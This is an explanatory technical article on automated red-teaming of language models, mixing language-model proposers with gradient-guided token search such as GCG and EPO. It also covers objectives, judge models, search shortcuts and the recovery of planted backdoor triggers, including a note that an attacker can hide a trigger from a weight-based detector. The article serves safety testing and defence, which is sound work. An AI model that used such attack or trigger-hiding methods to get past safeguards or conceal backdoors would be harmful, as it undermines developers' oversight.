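# Combining language-model proposals with gradient search for automated red-teaming

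## What is being combined, and why

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses. For a language model, this means looking for inputs that make it behave unsafely, for instance by insulting a user or leaking private data. Automated red-teaming uses a program to search for these inputs. In some methods, a second language model writes candidate inputs. In others, the program edits an input piece by piece, using calculations from inside the model under test to choose the edits. Hybrid methods do both. People who build them face questions that engineers faced earlier, when they began to speed up evolutionary search with local refinement and predictive models that need little compute.

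### Why testers look for bad inputs

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) use the case in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* to argue for finding such oversights before deployment. This is difficult because a language model accepts almost any text and, as Graham, Stevinson and colleagues point out in *ContextBench* (2025), testers do not know in advance which contexts will cause trouble.

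Developers who find a bad input first can put it to use. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has used a series of automated attackers in training every production model since GPT-5.2. The attacks serve as both training material and a measure of progress.

People can do this work by hand and are inventive at it, but they are expensive, and Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, note that crowdsourced attacks tend to follow templates. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that manual testing covers only a small part of the possible prompts and is hard for other testers to reproduce. These limits motivate automation, which Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, treat as a search problem. In their scheme, a searcher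 has a space of inputs, a goal that scores each input, and an operation that produces new inputs from old ones. Any procedure that produces new inputs in this way is an operator, and most of the decisions in a hybrid concern which operators to use and when.

### Tokens, losses and gradients

The model under test, or target model, reads text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. After each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To search for an input automatically, a tester needs a loss, a number that falls as the target comes closer to the behaviour in question. The loss may depend on the target's output or on its internals. For example, researchers who study what a model represents often choose an internal direction and look for text that activates it strongly, which is called text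 with a high feature activation.

A gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Tokens cannot change slightly, since no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", but the target represents them as lists of numbers, for which a program can calculate gradients. These gradients are used to calculate the token-gradient estimate, a first-order prediction of how much the loss will change if one token replaces another. Gradient search uses this estimate to choose which replacements to try. It therefore needs white-box access, meaning access to the target's weights and intermediate calculations. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs.

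Testers usually want readable text as well as a low loss, because an input that resembles ordinary writing is more likely to occur in use. The common measure of readability, or fluency, is cross-entropy. For a text of n tokens it is

H = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

the average surprise of a language model at each token given the ones before it. With natural logarithms, a token that the model expected with probability one half adds 0.7 to the sum, and a token it gave one chance in a thousand adds 6.9. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, measured twelve-token slices of a large text corpus and found a mean of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they regard anything below about 6 as within the range of normal text. Lower is not always better. A single word repeated many times is very predictable, and for that reason Graham and colleagues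 accept only outputs between 3 and 9. In a check on a subset of their texts, human ratings of fluency followed the measure closely, with a correlation of 0.94.

### Two ways to produce a candidate

A proposer is a language model that writes or rewrites candidate inputs for the search. Its text is readable, and it can change a whole sentence or topic in one step. Perez and colleagues had a language model write half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of them, which gave 18,444 failures that a person could read and sort into groups. Proposers are weaker at reaching a specific goal. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of internal features, along with texts known to activate them, and asked it to write a text that would activate each feature strongly. A gradient-based method reached a higher activation on 97% of the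 features. But GPT-4o did better than every gradient method in the comparison when the task was to rewrite one sentence of a story so that a particular word became the likely continuation, presumably because that goal is much easier to express in an instruction than an activation level is. GPT-4o was also only prompted, not trained for the task. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained for the purpose found more working attacks than human red-teamers did in scenarios from a 2025 competition. The weakness therefore applies mainly to untrained proposers and to goals that are hard to put into words.

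Gradient search has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can optimise a quantity that nobody knows how to describe. Thompson and colleagues ran it on a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model, that responds to phrases like "for example". The search found the misspelling "exmaple", which also activates the neuron, and the odd combination "i.e. for example", which activates it more than either phrase alone. A person scanning ordinary text would need a very large sample to come across either. But the method changes one token at a time and gets stuck where no single change helps. Graham and colleagues tested this with planted triggers, which are input patterns that researchers train into a model to measure whether a search recovers them. Their models answered science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared. The better of two gradient methods recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases,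 and neither method ever recovered a password of two or three tokens. Getting half a password right did not reduce the loss, so the search had no gradient to follow. Without a fluency constraint, gradient search also tends to produce strings that mix languages, punctuation and word fragments, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins observe in *ADAPT* (2026). *BayesPrompt* (2026) describes the same tendency and counters it by adding a prior over text to the objective, so that the optimisation favours fluent prompts.

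The two approaches developed separately. Ebrahimi and colleagues used gradient-guided token replacement against text classifiers in 2018. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) extended the idea to short token sequences that are specific to one model but disrupt it whatever text they are added to. Perez and colleagues contrasted their model-written questions with this work, arguing that nonsense strings do not represent the failures users will meet. In 2023 Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which most later gradient searches build on. Thompson and colleagues turned GCG into an evolutionary method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which keeps several prompts at once, each with a different balance between activation and fluency. In their notation, GCG is EPO with one prompt and no fluency term.

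Researchers soon began adding language-model proposers to gradient search. Graham and colleagues periodically pause EPO's gradient edits to have GPT-4o rewrite the prompts, while Cardoso and colleagues sample text from the target model's predictions and then edit it. Proposers have also become much stronger on their own. Wallace and colleagues trained one without access to the target's weights, using compute on the scale of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. They consider GCG-type searches complementary to their method, but say that these searches often need white-box access and many queries, and that the results transfer poorly to new models.

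### The same arrangement in engineering

In *An Enhanced Evolutionary Algorithm with a Surrogate Model*, Lian, Liou and Oyama set out to design a centrifugal pump. Eleven numbers define the design, including the radii of the rotor, the number of blades and the angles at which the blades end. A good pump delivers a high head (the pressure it adds, expressed as a height of fluid) for little input power. Engineers have to simulate a design to evaluate it, which can be slow. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, Jin mentions three-dimensional flow calculations that take more than ten hours each on a high-performance computer.

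An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, varies them and retains the better ones. The pump designers kept 120 shapes. One operator blended two parent shapes into a new one, and another added a small random amount to some of a shape's numbers. An algorithm like this surveys a wide range of designs but improves slowly once it is near a good one. Local search quickly follows the slopes from a single shape to the nearest optimum, but it stops there even if a much better design exists elsewhere. A memetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that also improves individual candidates by local search.

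Gradient search on the real simulator would take a great many runs, so Lian and colleagues fitted a smooth surface through shapes they had already simulated and ran the local search on that surface. The surface is a surrogate, a model that predicts a candidate's score with less computation than the simulator needs. After each local search, they ran the simulator on the result and compared the real improvement with the predicted one. Where the prediction had been poor, they shrank the region in which the next search could rely on the surface. With a limit of 10,000 simulator runs, the plain evolutionary algorithm did better at first, but the hybrid caught up after about 4,500 runs and then stayed ahead. The division of labour between evolutionary and local search carries over to other problems, but the size of the gain means little for them because it comes from one design problem with a handful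 of repetitions.

### Matching the parts

| Pump design | Hybrid red-teaming |
|---|---|
| A shape, given by eleven numbers | An input, given by its tokens |
| A simulator run | A run of the target model, with a score for the result |
| Blending and random variation | The proposer, as a learned operator |
| Local search along slopes | Gradient search |
| The fitted surface | The token-gradient estimate, or a small stand-in model that predicts scores |

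A learned operator is trained instead of written as a rule. The other correspondences are close, but some differences affect how much of the engineering experience applies.

The token-gradient estimate is an unusual surrogate because it is computed from the target model itself, at the current input, rather than fitted to earlier results. Lian and colleagues would like a surrogate to match the true function's value and slope at the current point, but their fitted surface guarantees only the value, since finding the real simulator's slopes requires too much computation. The token-gradient estimate matches both by construction, but it has to predict the effect of large steps. An engineer whose surrogate predicts badly can take a smaller step, and a small enough step makes almost any smooth prediction accurate, whereas in text the smallest step is a whole token.

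The reason for using a surrogate also differs. Running a target model once on a short prompt takes a fraction of a second, not ten hours, but there are too many candidates to run them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a twelve-token prompt has about 600,000 variants that differ from it in one token, and Thompson and colleagues ran 256 new prompts in each round. They used the estimate to draw up the shortlist from which those 256 came. Aircraft designers have used surrogates in a similar way. *Comparison of Methods for Developing and Using Dynamic Reduced Models* (Ni, 2002) describes "informed" operators that generate several candidate designs, rank them with a fast model and send only the most promising one to the simulator.

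The analogy is weakest for the proposer. In the pump problem, random variation can eventually reach any shape within the permitted bounds. Jin reports a belief among researchers that a surrogate does less harm when it guides operators than when it replaces true evaluations, because operators otherwise work at random and even inaccurate guidance should usually beat chance. This reasoning assumes that the model only biases random variation, whereas a proposer generates the variation itself. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), which studies language models as operators on computer programs, raises the possibility that repeated rewriting steers programs towards the standard forms favoured by the model's training, which would restrict the search unintentionally.

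### Misranking and omission

Surrogates and operators therefore go wrong in different ways, and the difference decides which remedies can work.

A surrogate can rank candidates in the wrong order. For example, it might predict a score of 0.9 for candidate A and 0.4 for candidate B when the true scores are 0.2 and 0.8. A search that relies on the surrogate alone may then settle on what Jin calls a false optimum, a candidate that is best according to the surrogate but not according to the true objective. Running the target model on both candidates corrects the error. A tester can also find errors among candidates the surrogate has already rejected by scoring a random sample of them. Cardoso and colleagues made a check of this kind on the token-gradient estimate. They drew replacement tokens without using the estimate, kept those that raised the activation, and looked up where the estimate had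 ranked them. Some were at the very bottom, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the estimate systematically underrated.

A language model that proposes test inputs can miss some that make the target misbehave. Suppose that one proposal in a million falls within a region of such inputs. The chance that N independent proposals all miss the region is (1 − 0.000001)^N, which for half a million proposals is about 61%. Some inputs can never be proposed at all. Perez and colleagues sampled each token of their questions only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 95% of the probability, so no text that needed a less likely token at any point could appear. Even accurate scores for the half-million questions don't show how the target would respond to questions the proposer did not write. Perez and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a run without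 failures is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested, and that a biased proposer will concentrate that distribution on certain topics and groups of people.

Statistics offers partial help through the "missing mass", which is the probability that the next draw from a distribution will be of a kind not yet seen. The classical Good-Turing estimate of it is the share of draws whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 30 of 1,000 test inputs are the only ones of their kind, the next input has about a 3% chance of being a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on the missing mass that stays valid while testing continues, and aims to cover how people will use a system after deployment. The missing mass is the right quantity for a tester who samples from real usage. When computed on a proposer's output,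 it estimates how much more variety that proposer has to offer, not how many kinds of failure the target has.

Theory cannot currently rule out omission either. *REPRO* (2026), a red-teaming method in which a language model does the rewriting, has a convergence property that holds if the rewriting eventually reaches every region of the input space with positive probability. The paper describes proving this condition as beyond the state of the art for any search based on a language model, and relies instead on restarts and structurally varied starting prompts. Examining the attacks found does not settle the question, because if they all resemble one another, the target may have only one weakness or the proposer may keep producing the same kind of attack. *Mutation Without Variation* points out that selection for high scores makes these explanations hard to distinguish.

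Candidates from a second source can reveal what the first source misses. In one case from Graham and colleagues, the published description of an internal feature was misleading, so GPT-4o, which worked from that description, wrote texts that missed what the feature responds to. EPO, which followed gradients and had no description, showed that the feature fires mostly on the number "1". Scoring GPT-4o's texts more carefully would not have revealed this. The case for a hybrid therefore depends on its two methods missing different things, and there is some evidence that they do. Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG with a search that builds prompts from the target model's own likely continuations, and found that each succeeded on features where the other failed. Their combination of the two reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of 486 features, and a higher activation than the continuation-based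 search on 84%.

Those features respond to partial progress, but planted triggers often do not. Both parts of a hybrid could miss a password of three tokens that rarely occur together in ordinary writing. The proposer would almost never write it, and the loss guiding gradient search would not fall until all three tokens were in place.

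## Choosing an objective that means what the tester wants

Whether the score stays flat until a whole password is in place depends partly on which score the tester chose. A search optimises an objective, which is a number the tester has picked to represent unsafe behaviour, and some inputs may raise that number without producing the behaviour. An engineer can expose a surrogate's false optimum by running the true evaluation, but more computation does not help here because the evaluation itself measures the wrong thing.

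### Four kinds of objective

The common objectives differ in what the tester has to know beforehand and in how much access to the target model they need.

| Objective | What the tester supplies | Access to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a chosen reply | The reply, or its opening words | Output probabilities, and weights for gradients |
| Difference between two output scores | One token that stands for the behaviour and one or more that stand for its absence | Output scores, and weights for gradients |
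| Feature activation | An internal direction linked to the behaviour | Weights and intermediate calculations |
| A judge model's rating | A description of the behaviour and a scoring guide | Replies only |

To use the likelihood of a chosen reply, a tester writes down a reply y that would count as a failure, often only its opening words, and searches for an input x that maximises

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

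Gradient search can work on this formula directly, but a reply can open as planned and still turn out harmless. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a search that raised the probability of the chosen opening of a harmful answer above 60%, but the model, Gemma 1.1 7B, then completed the answer harmlessly. They call such an objective inconsistent because improving its value does not necessarily bring the search closer to the behaviour the tester wants.

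The same objective also gives no credit to an input that produces the unsafe behaviour in different words, so a model can look safer than it is. Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed reply with the average rating that a judge model gave to the target's own replies. With the other settings unchanged, the success rate of GCG, the plain gradient search, on Llama 3 8B rose from 35% to 73%. Random token edits selected using the new objective did better than gradient-guided edits under the old one. The same judge guided the search and scored the results, which may account for part of the rise, but a gap this large suggests that much of the model's apparent robustness came from the old objective. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), inputs optimised for a fixed reply led models to recite it word for word, which is weak evidence of what they would write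 on their own. An objective based on the entropy of the output gave replies closer to the models' usual style.

An objective based on the difference between two output scores doesn't require generating a whole reply. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Thompson and colleagues subtract the highest logit among all other tokens from the target token's logit. This measure changes smoothly, and a positive value means that the target token is the most likely one. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses the difference between French and English logits to study a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that makes a model switch from English to French.

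This works only if a single token can stand for the behaviour, and the result depends on which alternatives that token is compared with. Suppose a tester compares a wanted word, at 1% probability, with one particular unwanted word, at 20%. The logit difference is ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0. An edit that cuts the unwanted word to 0.01% raises the difference to 4.6 even if the wanted word stays at 1%. Thompson and colleagues' version rules this out by comparing the wanted word with every alternative.

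Maximising a feature's activation doesn't require specifying an output, but the tester has to know which internal direction to target, and that direction may respond to several things. The neuron for which Thompson and colleagues found the misspelling "exmaple" responds mainly to example-related phrases at activations above 5, but many unrelated prompts produce lower activations. A strong activation can also accompany a behaviour without causing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching triggers with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features. Some features detected the trigger but gave no useful control over the output. The features that did control it were in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. *Language-Switching Triggers* found that the trigger's signal crosses the middle layers in directions separate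 from those the model uses for ordinary language identity, so a tester who optimised an ordinary "French" feature in those layers would be targeting the wrong direction.

In other cases the signal helps find text related to the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with a fixed deployment string. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them produced the hostile sentence. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that methods based on internal features recovered triggers from toy models and failed in more realistic settings.

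A judge model reads the target's reply and rates it, so its score comes closest to what a tester would ask for. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) needs only a goal in plain language, a rubric for that goal and the target's replies. A search can still drift towards an easier goal, or towards replies that are detailed and alarming but off-topic. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) counters this by multiplying its judge's subscores, which run from 0 to 10, so a reply must do well on all of them. An off-topic reply that scores 0 for relevance, 9 for harm and 9 for detail would average 6 but have a product of 0.

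Multiplication makes the rating stricter but doesn't make it a better guide for the search. Geisler and colleagues found that their judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they give little indication of whether a failed input nearly succeeded. They also describe current judges as imperfect, though they saw no systematic errors in a random sample of their results.

### Shortcuts

A search can improve its objective without producing what the tester wants, as Graham and colleagues found with their benchmark, ContextBench. In one of its stories, economists find a young politician's healthcare plan to be "sound". The task was to rewrite one sentence so that "rash" became more likely. A person would presumably write that the politician had drawn up the plan in a hurry. EPO, the gradient method with a fluency term, wrote a garbled sentence containing "shingles", "fever" and "headache".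 The model then favoured "rash" in its medical sense, so the logit difference improved even though the story no longer made sense.

In another story, a man installs new locks and an alarm. EPO made "vulnerable" a more likely description of his house than "secure" by adding "however" to the end of the sentence. More often, the search wrote the wanted word into the story. Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories by hand and found this in eight of EPO's solutions and eight of GCG's, which is too many to ignore even in a small sample. Double meanings and added conjunctions were rare, with at most one or two cases of each, and most solutions used none of these tricks.

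Inserting the word is also the easiest shortcut to block. Thompson and colleagues reject every prompt that contains the wanted word in any capitalisation, because otherwise their search often repeats it several times. With "dog" forbidden, their highest-scoring prompts for that word contained "canine". Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on the tester's question. Such a prompt is a reasonable answer for a tester asking what leads the model to write "dog", but a poor one for a tester who wanted a scene with a dog in it. Graham and colleagues similarly argue that if a feature responds to a spelling rather than a concept, the shortcut reveals something true about the feature. They therefore read the shortcuts to separate informative ones from useless ones, which a filter on forbidden words cannot do.

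### Recovering planted triggers

Planted triggers test an objective harder than stories do, because a trigger has a known answer while a story has many acceptable solutions. ContextBench contains ten models with planted triggers, of four kinds. For the password and auditing models, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models on multiple-choice science questions. Half of the questions followed a prefix containing the trigger, and training rewarded wrong answers to those questions. The other models came from earlier research. The search maximised the logits of tokens that belong to the planted behaviour. The main measure was whether the search recovered the trigger, judged on 50 randomly chosen outputs per method.

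| Trigger | Planted behaviour | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token password, "flower" | Wrong answers | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password, "blooming flower" | Wrong answers | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password, "lovely blooming flower" | Wrong answers | 0% | 0% |
| A system log indicating an audit | Wrong answers | 0% | 0% |
| News headlines from July 2023 | A fixed hostile sentence | 1.1 out of 10 | 0 out of 10 |

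With 50 outputs, the gap between 5.1% and 2.5% is about one output, so it is weak evidence that EPO is better. For headlines, the score is GPT-4o's rating of how closely a text resembled a real headline. EPO's texts did include suitable subjects, such as the war in Ukraine. For the audit trigger, GPT-4o had to pick the odd one out from three real triggers and one generated text, and it picked the generated text every time. The remaining models stop refusing when they see a password of five to eleven tokens, and EPO didn't recover any of these passwords either.

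The zeros for longer passwords follow from the missing signal. Suppose the password is ABC and the current prompt contains none of it. Putting any one of these tokens in the right place hardly changes the logits for wrong answers, so selection doesn't favor keeping it. The search has to reach two correct tokens by luck before a third raises the score. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a random pair of tokens has a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of matching a given pair. A one-token password is a single replacement away from any prompt, but the program still has to try that replacement. It computes the token-gradient estimate at a prompt without the password, so the estimate may not rank the right token highly.

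Other edits improve the score in the meantime, and the search follows those. Some of EPO's outputs confused the model into a wrong answer by adding a new question before the original one. Others redirected it to a different task, such as naming the letters of an alphabet. An unfinished remark about Japanese women caused wrong answers for no apparent reason.

How flat the score is depends on the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to print a hostile sentence after a five-token trigger, then tried random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest, a 270-million-parameter model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Models based on Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, and those based on Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to fragments. A search would have partial progress to follow in the first two cases,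 but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses.

Graham and colleagues suspected that their logit objective was too indirect, and tested this on the audit trigger. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in a model's activations that best separates texts with the trigger from texts without it. They then ran EPO again with activation along that direction as the objective. The resulting texts were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. This figure is not directly comparable to the 0% in the table, which is the rate of recovered triggers. The change is still striking, since the search method was the same. Presumably the probe's score rises gradually as a text begins to resemble an audit log, so the search can improve the text in small steps.

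However, Graham and colleagues needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, and a tester looking for an unknown trigger has none. The experiment therefore shows that EPO can find a trigger of this kind when the objective targets it, but not how a tester would get such an objective.

One way to build an objective is to use the general effects that triggers have on a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues score a candidate phrase by whether it receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, whether the output becomes unusually predictable, and whether the reply departs from the normal one. The score can be computed without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. Their candidates come from training text that the poisoned models reproduce when sampled, not from gradient search. The method found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed output. A phrase that makes the model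 stop at once or repeat one token would also score well for predictability, so the formula penalises both.

Another source is the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from and looks for tokens that the changes affect unusually strongly compared with a few clean fine-tunes. In 14 of 14 ordinary cases on two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". Such a result gives part of the phrase without any signal from the output, and a proposer could then suggest ways to complete it. A serious gap in the method is that an attacker can hide the trigger from it, without weakening the planted behaviour, by including Khilar's statistic in the training loss.

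### The fluency penalty

Testers who want natural text usually add fluency to whichever score they have chosen. Thompson and colleagues maximise

L(x) = f(x) − λH(x),

where f is the score, such as a feature activation, and H is the cross-entropy of the input, the average surprise per token. The weight λ is a price: it sets how much activation the search will give up to reduce the average surprise by one unit. Take a garbled prompt with an activation of 10 and a cross-entropy of 9, and a readable one with 7 and 5. At λ = 0.5 the garbled prompt wins by 5.5 to 4.5. At λ = 1 the readable one wins by 2 to 1. The preference changes at λ = 0.75, where three units of activation are worth exactly four units of surprise.

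The right weight on cross-entropy depends on the size of the feature's activations. If another feature's activations run into the hundreds, a weight of 0.75 will hardly affect which prompt is chosen. Thompson and colleagues therefore use eight weights at once, from 0.1 to 10, and let the tester choose among the results. Among their prompts for "dog", one with a cross-entropy of about 5.3, within the range of ordinary text, had a logit difference of 3.24. The prompt with the highest logit difference, 4.62, was less fluent, with a cross-entropy of 9.8.

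A penalty might also help the search itself by steering it away from dead ends in garbled text. Cardoso and colleagues tested this while developing ADAPT, their hybrid method. They ran GCG on 50 features, chosen to include many difficult ones, with penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Larger weights hindered the search across the whole set. ADAPT still includes a penalty, but introduces it gradually so that it barely affects the early search, and can exempt prompts whose cross-entropy is already below a threshold. The GCG test applied a constant weight from the start, and Cardoso and colleagues note that it does not show whether a delayed penalty does harm.

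To test whether fluency makes the results easier to interpret, three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 to 5. The scores measured how clearly each prompt showed the pattern that the feature detects, not how well it read. GCG with a fluency penalty of weight 1 did no better than GCG without a penalty, while ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than both. Among the prompts from GCG without a penalty, those with higher activations tended to be clearer (correlation 0.645). For someone studying a feature, a better search therefore helped more than a constant fluency penalty.

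A tester looking for inputs that users might plausibly write has more reason to add a fluency penalty. But the penalty favours generic sentences, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge, and it does little to stop shortcuts that read naturally, such as an added "however".

### Confirming a find

Whatever objective the search uses, the tester should check the results with a measure that wasn't used in the search. For a planted trigger, the obvious check is whether the input produces the planted behaviour. Graham and colleagues placed the prefixes from their searches before ten science questions and counted correct answers, with random prefixes and real triggers for comparison. Prefixes from EPO and GCG lowered the password models' accuracy, but less than the real triggers did and less consistently. A tester could conclude that these inputs cause wrong answers, but not that the search had found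 the password.

The check should also use material that wasn't used to select the phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues ranked candidate phrases on three prompts and then measured their effect on 24 others, so a phrase that happened to suit the first three would have no advantage in the measurement. They ran the same procedure on 13 models without planted triggers and flagged none of them. Khilar's test models were trained to answer honestly when given decoys, which are phrases that share some of the trigger's wording. A method that only detects unusual prefixes can pick a decoy and fail.

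Where a judge guides the search, a different judge should score the results. *Value Probes* (2026) uses one judge call during the search and a separate one afterwards to score every branch of the finished run. The two calls share much of their prompt, including any rubric for the behaviour, so a mistake in the rubric would affect both. Geisler and colleagues went further in a second version of their experiment, using one judge model for the search and another for the final scores. The judge-based objective still did better on Llama 3 8B, by 69% to 57%. Its lead was much larger when a single judge did both jobs, but the second version also used a different search algorithm, so the change of judge may not fully explain the difference.

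## How gradient search over tokens works, and how much the gradient tells it

Once a tester has chosen an objective, the search tries to improve an input one edit at a time. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to choose which token replacements to test, then tests them on the target model. Because of these tests, the search can still work when the gradient is quite inaccurate. Experiments so far have produced mixed results on whether the gradient helps much.

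### One round of GCG

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, start from a method that would be too slow to use. A program could try every one-token replacement in an input, make the best one, and repeat. But with 20 editable tokens and the 32,000-token vocabulary of the Llama 2 models, each round would need about 640,000 tests. GCG uses the gradient to reduce these to 512. With the settings of the original experiments, one round has five steps:

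1. Run the target model on the current input, compute the loss, and work backwards through the model to get the gradient for every vocabulary token at every editable position.
2. At each position, rank the vocabulary by gradient and keep the 256 most promising tokens. For 20 positions this gives a shortlist of 5,120 replacements.
3. Draw a batch of 512 replacements, each time picking a position at random and then a random token from that position's shortlist.
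4. Run the target model on all 512 variants and compute their true losses.
5. Keep the variant with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

The last step makes the search greedy, and "coordinate" refers to changing one position at a time. Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds, so a full search takes 256,000 test runs. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) applied GCG to the harmless task of recovering an unknown input from a model's output. Its settings required about 490,700 test runs.

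Nearly all of these runs occur in step 4. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) count one forward and one backward pass to choose the batch, and 512 forward passes to test it. They save time by using a smaller model to filter the batch first.

The program draws its batch at random, so a good replacement can stay on the shortlist for several rounds before the program tries it. Each of the 5,120 replacements has about a 10% chance of entering a given batch. In step 5, the program accepts the best variant in the batch even if all 512 are worse than the current input. This can help it move away from a poor input, but a tester has to save the best input seen so far. The version in *GPT, But Backwards* accepts a replacement only if it lowers the loss.

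Before step 4, some implementations filter out token sequences that nobody could produce by typing. For example, the search may choose two tokens, such as "hel" and "lo", that the tokenizer would merge into one when given the same text. *TROPT* (2026), a framework for running many text-optimisation methods under common settings, includes this filter.

AutoPrompt, an earlier method, differs from GCG mainly in step 3, where it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same batch size and shortlist length and asked them to make a model output a given string exactly. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. Both methods build their shortlists from the same kind of gradient, so the difference comes from how they distribute their tests across positions.

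Two other methods in that comparison, PEZ and GBDA, rely more heavily on the gradient. They optimise continuous stand-ins for tokens, and neither produced an exact match on either model. Zhao and colleagues think large models probably magnify the difference between a continuous stand-in and a real token.

### Deriving the estimate

The gradient in step 1 depends on writing each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the item present and a 0 for every other item in the vocabulary. *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi and colleagues' method for fooling text classifiers, did this for single characters. It used the gradient with respect to the vector to estimate which character change would raise the classifier's loss most. It then combined changes with a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once, whereas GCG keeps only one input.

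A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and the embeddings form the rows of a matrix E. Multiplying the one-hot vector for token a by E gives the same result as looking up row a, but a program can differentiate the multiplication and not the lookup.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, and H the matrix of second derivatives there. If token v replaces token a, Taylor's theorem gives

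L(v) − L(a) = (E_v − E_a)·g + ½ (E_v − E_a)ᵀ H (E_v − E_a) + …

The token-gradient estimate keeps the first term and drops the rest:

ΔL ≈ (E_v − E_a)·g.

By the chain rule, the one-hot gradient has an entry d_v = E_v·g for each token v, so the estimate is d_v − d_a. One backward pass therefore gives this estimate for every replacement at every position.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and that "cat" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0.9, 0.4) and "car" is (0.2, 0.9). The current token is "cat", and g is (2, −1). The one-hot gradient has the entries 2 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and −0.5 for "car". Subtracting the entry for "cat" gives predicted changes of −0.6 for "dog" and −2.5 for "car". GCG can rank the candidates at a position by their raw entries, because subtracting the same number from all of them doesn't change their order. A search that compared candidates at different positions would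 have to do the subtraction, because the subtracted entry, d_a, varies with the position.

The dropped terms cause the errors, and the largest of them usually grows with the square of the distance between the two embeddings. In the example, "car" gets the more favorable prediction partly because it is farther from "cat", but that distance is also a reason to trust the prediction less.

The estimate has a second limitation, which would remain even if it were exact for single replacements. Its prediction for two simultaneous replacements is the sum of the separate predictions, so it has no way of registering that two changes work only together. Stambler (2026), in *P(Yes)*, gives a clear case from a seating puzzle, where a language model scores complete answers by its probability of calling them correct. One wrong answer puts Ana and Dev in seat 2 and Ben in seat 1. If Ben moves to seat 4,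 Ana and Dev still clash. If Dev moves to seat 1, he clashes with Ben. Making both moves solves the puzzle and raises the score from 0.14 to 0.80. Stambler measures such effects as

ψ = ΔE(both changes) − ΔE(first) − ΔE(second),

where E is the negative logarithm of the score. Whenever ψ is not zero, adding the single changes together gives the wrong answer. His program finds ψ by testing pairs of changes directly, which is practical with four guests and four seats but not with 20 positions and 32,000 tokens.

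### When the estimate prefers the worst token

A one-variable loss function shows what the true-loss check can and cannot repair. Suppose an input has a single position, each token's embedding is one number e, and the loss is (e − 1)². The current token is at e = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. The estimated change in loss from switching to a candidate at e is therefore −2e, which omits only the e² term of the true change.

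| Candidate | Predicted change | Dropped term | True change | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.9 | −1.8 | +0.81 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| e = 1.2 | −2.4 | +1.44 | −0.96 | 0.04 |
| e = 3 | −6 | +9 | +3 | 4 |

The estimate ranks the three candidates in the reverse of their true order. It extends the slope at e = 0 in a straight line, so it always ranks the candidate farthest to the right first, but the real loss rises after e = 1.

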